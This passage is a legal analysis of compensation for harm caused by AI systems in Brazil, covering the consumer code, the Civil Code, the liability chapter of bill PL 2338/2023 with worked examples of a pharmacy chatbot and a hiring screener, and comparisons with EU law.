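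Contract terms can't take away the customer's claim. Article 25 bans clauses that exclude or reduce compensation, and article 51 voids clauses that transfer the supplier's responsibility to third parties or force consumers into arbitration. The pharmacy's terms of use therefore can't make only the developer liable for mistakes. If the integrator accepted a cap on the developer's liability, the developer can't apply it to the customer, because she never agreed to it.

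Such a cap may well be valid between businesses. If the pharmacy is not a consumer, the consumer code's bans don't protect it. Even if it is a consumer, article 51 allows a supplier to limit compensation to a company in justified situations.

### Recourse after the victim has been paid

If the customer collects the full R$100,000 from the pharmacy, Article 13, sole paragraph, entitles the pharmacy to recover from the others according to their part in causing the harm. Assuming the pharmacy's own share is R$20,000, it can recover R$30,000 from the integrator and R$50,000 from the developer. Although the rule appears in the article on sellers, its wording covers anyone who pays the victim.

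The pharmacy can't bring the other two companies into the customer's lawsuit to argue about these shares. Article 88 forbids this, and the STJ (2018) explains that the ban speeds up the case and the victim's compensation. The pharmacy has to make its recourse claim in a separate case, or later in the same proceedings. The outcome depends on whether the developer pays:

| Situation | Customer receives | Pharmacy bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
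|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone pays | R$100,000 | R$20,000 | R$30,000 | R$50,000 |
| Developer can't be reached | R$100,000 | R$70,000 | R$30,000 | R$0 |
| Each owes only its share, and developer can't be reached | R$50,000 | R$20,000 | R$30,000 | R$0 |

Joint liability makes the pharmacy, rather than the customer, bear the risk that the developer never pays. Without it, the customer would lose R$50,000 and have to pursue the pharmacy and the integrator separately for the rest.

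If the developer is insolvent rather than just out of reach, article 283 of the Civil Code divides its share equally among the other debtors. Here, that would add R$25,000 to each company's loss, so the pharmacy would bear R$45,000 and the integrator R$55,000.

### The burden on small deployers

A small pharmacy can reasonably object that this is unfair, because it can't inspect the model and could end up paying R$70,000 for a mistake that was mostly the developer's. Idec accepts that deployers are vulnerable and know much less than developers, but it still supports strict and joint liability, which it believes encourages companies to monitor quality along the whole chain. Yeung (2026), in *Uber, Airbnb e iFood*, similarly treats liability as a way to prevent harm as well as to distribute losses.

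A pharmacy that can negotiate its contracts can use them, along with recourse claims, to move the cost to the company that caused the harm. This works badly if the integrator offers standard terms that cap its liability at, say, R$10,000. If that cap is valid and the pharmacy cannot recover from the developer, the pharmacy bears R$90,000 of a R$100,000 loss.

Still, the pharmacy, unlike its customer, can block dosage questions, buy insurance or choose another supplier. It could also insist on an integrator that has assets in Brazil and accepts responsibility for the model as well as its own work. That integrator would owe the pharmacy R$80,000 and would then itself have to pursue the developer.

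## What bill PL 2338/2023 would change, and the dispute over it

If Congress passed PL 2338/2023 as the Senate approved it, the pharmacy's customer would still sue the same companies under the consumer code for the same R$100,000, but she would find some facts easier to prove. The bill's liability chapter matters more to people harmed by AI outside a consumer relation, and most of the dispute over the chapter is about them.

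A Senate commission of legal experts wrote the first version of the bill in 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. Senators then proposed more than 240 amendments. On 10 December 2024 the Senate adopted a rewritten text with only four senators recorded against it, according to the Senado Federal's official record of the bill's progress, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

### The two versions of the liability chapter

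In the jurists' draft, liability depended on how dangerous the AI system was. Article 27 required developers and deployers to compensate in full for the harm their systems caused, however autonomous the system. Liability was strict for high-risk systems (a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical diagnosis) and excessive-risk systems (uses the draft would ban), and each company was liable "according to its part" in the harm. For all other systems, the draft presumed fault, so a company could escape liability by proving it had been careful.

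Under Article 28 of the draft, a company could avoid liability by showing that it had not released, used or profited from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an event foreign to its business was the sole cause of the harm. Article 29 kept harm to consumers under the consumer code.

Under the Senate text, the liability rules depend instead on the legal relationship between the victim and the company. Article 35 keeps consumer relations under the consumer code. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws, and gives judges criteria for choosing between fault and strict liability. Porto's *Direito Digital* reproduces the liability chapter in full.

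| Type of case | Jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consumers | Consumer code (art. 29) | Consumer code (art. 35) |
| Other harm, high or excessive risk | Strict liability, each company according to its part (art. 27, § 1) | Civil Code or special law, with the judge weighing autonomy, risk and the nature of the parties (art. 36) |
| Other harm, lower risk | Presumed fault (art. 27, § 2) | The same rule as for high risk (art. 36) |
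| Burden of proof | Reversed for lower-risk systems | Reversed by the judge in two situations, whatever the risk (art. 37) |

Article 36 does not specify whether each of its criteria counts for or against strict liability. A judge would presumably treat greater autonomy and higher risk as reasons for it, but the article sets no threshold for either. Mulholland objects that courts would have to decide this case by case and could contradict each other. The criticism is fair, although the Civil Code already gives judges much the same task when they decide which activities are risky by nature.

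A supplier might cite article 36 against a consumer, arguing that its chatbot is low-risk and that the supplier should pay only if it was careless. This argument should fail because the article's criteria do not apply where legislation provides otherwise, as articles 12 and 14 of the consumer code do.

The last two articles of the chapter preserve existing liability. Under article 38, companies testing AI in a supervised environment remain liable for harm to third parties. If a bank tests a financial assistant under a regulator's supervision and the assistant sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank can't use the test as a defense. Under article 39, liability rules in special laws stay in force. Mulholland gives medical and environmental liability as examples.

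### What would change for consumers

Consumers would gain most from article 37, under which a judge "shall reverse" the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage, or when the way the AI system works makes it excessively onerous for her to prove the requirements of liability. The article applies to any "victim", and article 35 keeps the bill's other rules available in consumer cases, so the pharmacy's customer could rely on article 37.

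Article 37 of the bill would add nothing on the defect itself, because the supplier already bears that burden of proof, but it could help her with causation. Suppose she was taking three other medicines, and the pharmacy argues that one of them made her ill. Under article 6, VIII of the code, the judge can decide whether to make the pharmacy prove this. Under article 37, the judge would have to make the pharmacy prove it once satisfied that she was at a disadvantage.

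Mulholland calls this rule the chapter's most significant innovation but considers it incomplete, because the bill does not define how difficult proof must be for the rule to apply. She fears that victims who can afford technical experts will find it easier to show that a system is too opaque. The first ground reduces that problem for consumers, because someone who can't afford an expert is at a disadvantage for that reason and doesn't also have to show that the system is opaque.

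Mulholland contrasts article 37 with the general law, which she says has no such rule, but article 373, paragraph 1 of the Code of Civil Procedure already lets a judge shift the burden of proof when proof is impossible or excessively difficult for one side. Mulholland herself cites a similar rule in the data protection law. Article 37 would require the judge to reverse the burden when the conditions are met.

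Article 37 may also go too far. Harm is one of the requirements of liability, so on a literal reading the pharmacy might have to prove that its customer never fell ill, though courts would probably read the article more narrowly. The Code of Civil Procedure forbids judges to shift the burden of proof to a party that can't realistically meet it, but article 37 has no such limit. A developer might therefore lose a case simply because nobody can explain its model's answer. There is a decent argument for that result, since the developer chose to sell the model, but the Chamber of Deputies should make that choice deliberately.

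The bill's rules outside the liability chapter could produce useful evidence. Porto lists among the bill's main features transparency duties and algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of a system's likely effects on people. If the integrator had to assess the chatbot and recorded that it often confused adult and child doses, the pharmacy would struggle to argue that its service was safe.

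The bill's liability chapter does not settle whether the consumer code makes suppliers liable for dangers that nobody could have known about, or whether the code treats a foundation model as a component of the integrator's chatbot.

### A job applicant outside the consumer code

Suppose an engineering company uses an AI system to screen job applications. The system treats any gap in employment as a sign of poor performance, so it rejects a well-qualified woman who spent two years caring for her father. She stays unemployed for months and loses R$40,000.

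She is probably not a consumer. She bought nothing from the company, and the company used the software to run its own business. She might argue that she is a bystander victim under article 17, but that article extends protection from defective products and services in the consumer market, and a screening system sold to employers is a poor fit. (If she had applied through a job site where she had an account, she might be a consumer of the site.)

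Under the Civil Code's ordinary rule, she has to prove that the company was careless, for instance by showing that it never checked whom the system was rejecting. Otherwise, she has to persuade the judge that automated screening is risky by nature.

Under the jurists' draft she would not need to do either, because the draft listed recruitment as high-risk. But if the words "according to its part" mean that each company owes the victim only its own share, she bears the loss when one of them can't pay. The pharmacy's customer doesn't face that risk, because the consumer code makes the companies jointly liable.

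Her claim would still fall under the Civil Code in the Senate text, but with the burden of proof reversed. She can't inspect the system, so the judge should make the company prove that it chose and monitored the software carefully. A judge could go further and apply strict liability, citing the system's risk under article 36.

Idec wanted a simpler rule, with strict and joint liability for all AI systems. To compare the four, assume that the company's share of the harm is R$16,000 and the developer's is R$24,000, and that the developer is abroad and out of reach. The Civil Code makes people who jointly cause a harm each liable for all of it. If the judge does not treat screening as a case for strict liability under the Civil Code, the applicant recovers:

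| Rule | If the company was careless | If the company was careful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil Code today | R$40,000, if she can prove it | R$0 |
| Jurists' draft | R$16,000 | R$16,000 |
| Senate text | R$40,000 | R$0, if the company can prove it |
| Idec's proposal | R$40,000 | R$40,000 |

So the draft is not always better for victims than the Senate text that replaced it. The draft protects the applicant even when the company was careful, but she may do better under the Senate text if the company was careless and the developer has disappeared.

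All these sums apply only if she would have got the job. Even under strict liability, a court might award only a quarter of her lost pay if she was one of four equally strong candidates. Brazilian courts compensate lost chances this way. In a 2005 case about a television quiz, the STJ awarded a contestant a quarter of the money at stake because the faulty question offered four answers.

### Is existing law enough?

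In 2019, before the bill existed, Tepedino and da Guia Silva argued for relying on existing law. In the passage Mulholland quotes, they argue that judges can adapt old rules to new problems by interpreting those rules in light of the legal system's values. They accept legislation where it proves indispensable, so they do not rule out an AI statute. Bessa and Nunes also defend existing law, but their argument concerns the consumer code, which can't help the job applicant.

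Mulholland replies that the Senate text merely states the obvious, because both codes would apply without it. She is largely right, but stating the rule can still be useful. If Congress passed an AI law that did not mention the consumer code, suppliers would argue that the newer and more specific law had displaced it, and Article 35 rules out that argument.

Her more serious criticism is that the Senate removed an incentive for companies to assess dangers in advance, document their decisions and take precautions. She argues that the jurists' draft created this incentive by tying strict liability to risk.

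The Senate removed very little for consumers, since both versions of the bill leave them under the consumer code. The Senate text drops the automatic link between a system's risk category and compensation, but it keeps risk categories and impact assessments as regulatory duties. Mulholland therefore overstates the change when she writes that the text abandons continuous assessment.

That link does matter outside consumer relations. Under a fault rule, a company that has taken reasonable care isn't liable for the mistakes that remain, so it has little financial reason to reduce them further. Under strict liability, it pays for those mistakes and saves money whenever it prevents one. Mulholland describes assessments and documentation as ways for companies to avoid or reduce their liability, but that fits the draft's presumed-fault rule better than its strict one, under which good documentation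 doesn't free a company from liability.

Businesses reasonably object that, under both the draft and Idec's proposal, a company would owe the applicant R$40,000 if software rejected her by mistake, but nothing if a human recruiter made the same mistake honestly and with reasonable care. The best answer is that software can repeat the mistake on a much larger scale. A recruiter with a mistaken belief about employment gaps might reject a few dozen people, while one system used by hundreds of employers can reject thousands, none of whom will find out why. This answer is persuasive for recruitment and credit but much less so for a program that schedules meetings, which is a reason to prefer the draft's risk categories to Idec's blanket rule. Strict liability for high-risk systems, with *joint* liability towards the victim, would protect the applicant better than either version of the bill.

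Mulholland also suggests that the Senate's change served companies opposed to stricter liability. She infers this from what the text does rather than from evidence of lobbying. The Senate's AI committee heard from a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry and a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, at a hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024. But their appearance doesn't show that either organisation changed the liability chapter.

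### The comparison with Europe

Mulholland argues that Brazil is moving away from the international trend, because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by risk, as the jurists' draft did. The classifications are similar, but the AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, while a person injured by an AI system has to find a right to damages in other laws. The Act's closest Brazilian equivalent is the regulatory part of PL 2338/2023, where the Senate kept the risk categories.

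The EU has made a choice on compensation much like the Senate's. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. It did not propose strict liability, even for high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

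The EU relies instead on a revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable without fault. Brazil would have roughly the same kind of general consumer-style regime adapted to AI if its courts applied the consumer code sensibly.

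The directive protects victims less than the consumer code does in some respects. The victim normally has to prove the defect, and the manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not reveal it, unless the member state has removed that defence. The directive would not help the job applicant, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough by itself for a claim.

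But it does contain presumptions of the kind Mulholland wants. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The court also presumes causation when a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. These rules are more precise than article 37, and they support her argument about causation much better than the AI Act supports her argument about risk categories.

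### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Congresso em Foco reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee to examine it and chose deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, who writes the committee's opinion. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

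The vote has been delayed repeatedly since then. In June 2026, Motta postponed it because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

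Ribeiro's opinion was still pending in early December 2026. Motta had just announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear unfinished business and pass the 2027 budget (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). Until Ribeiro presents his opinion, the Senate's articles 35 to 39 are the best guide to what the law might be, but he could rewrite them.

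The delay doesn't show that deputies disagree about liability, because the bill covers many other contested subjects. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) describes one of them, a duty on AI developers to pay copyright holders.

### Two related bills

On 23 June 2026 the Chamber's committee on science, technology and innovation approved a separate text on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. It combines PLs 4.089/2024, 5.441/2025 and 6.586/2025. It would require transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

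These duties would mostly help before a dispute becomes a claim for damages. A right to human review, for example, would have helped the dentist whose internet provider cut her off. The duties could also support a claim under the consumer code. If a company concealed that its advice came from an AI system, a consumer could argue that it had provided inadequate information about the service's risks. One committee has approved the text, but it is not yet law.

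PL 4/2025, a proposed reform of the Civil Code, has a chapter on AI. According to Porto's summary, it would require AI development to respect personality rights (such as rights over one's name, image and reputation) and to provide for civil liability with full compensation. This would not close the job applicant's gap by itself, because full compensation determines how much a liable company pays, not whether it is liable without fault.

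The same chapter would require a person's consent, or their heirs' consent if the person has died, before anyone uses AI to create images of them. That rule covers only images, so the announcer who sued over an AI-generated voice would still have to rely on his general personality rights.
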